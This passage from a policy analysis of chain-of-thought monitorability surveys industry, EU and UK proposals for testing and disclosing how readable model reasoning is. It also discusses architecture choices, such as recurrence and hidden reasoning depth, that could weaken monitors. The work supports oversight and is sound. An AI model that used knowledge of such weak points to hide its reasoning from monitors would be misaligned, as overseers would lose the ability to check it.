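Industry advice mostly concerns testing finished models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from a body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, treats monitoring as one of several layers of defence. It warns that later development choices could easily destroy the method. It recommends standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful the written reasoning is, and publishing the results in model cards. The warning applies to the choice of architecture, but developers can test a finished model only after they have made that choice and paid for the training run.

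Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further and suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can keep following a model's reasoning. This is too broad as a rule, because K3's mixer is recurrent yet raises hidden depth far less than latent reasoning would. A limit on hidden depth would separate K3 from latent reasoning better than a ban on recurrence.

Disclosure is also incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outside researchers access to the reasoning and publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems from it, and how much it helps the monitors. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four.

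According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the reporting that Korbak and colleagues asked for into a filing with the Commission's AI Office. At least one regulator therefore has a routine way to learn that a new model is harder to monitor than the last. But the code is voluntary, and filing with the AI Office doesn't make the result available to other laboratories or the public, who would need it to judge whether rivals are giving up readable reasoning too.

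The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, addressed the architectural risk more directly in its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*. Redwood cites its finding that some architecture changes could significantly reduce how much monitors learn from written reasoning. That supports asking about a design before training, since model cards and tests of the finished model come only afterward.

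Redwood proposes that companies report NLS depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. If the number of passes can vary, they would report the greatest depth they use in practice. They would also disclose whether they had trained a model on the outputs of a deeper one. To protect trade secrets, a company could give its depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way for both. If Pachocki had compared Astra with Gemma 3 instead of GPT-4, outsiders could have calculated Astra's depth without learning how many layers it has or how often it repeats them.
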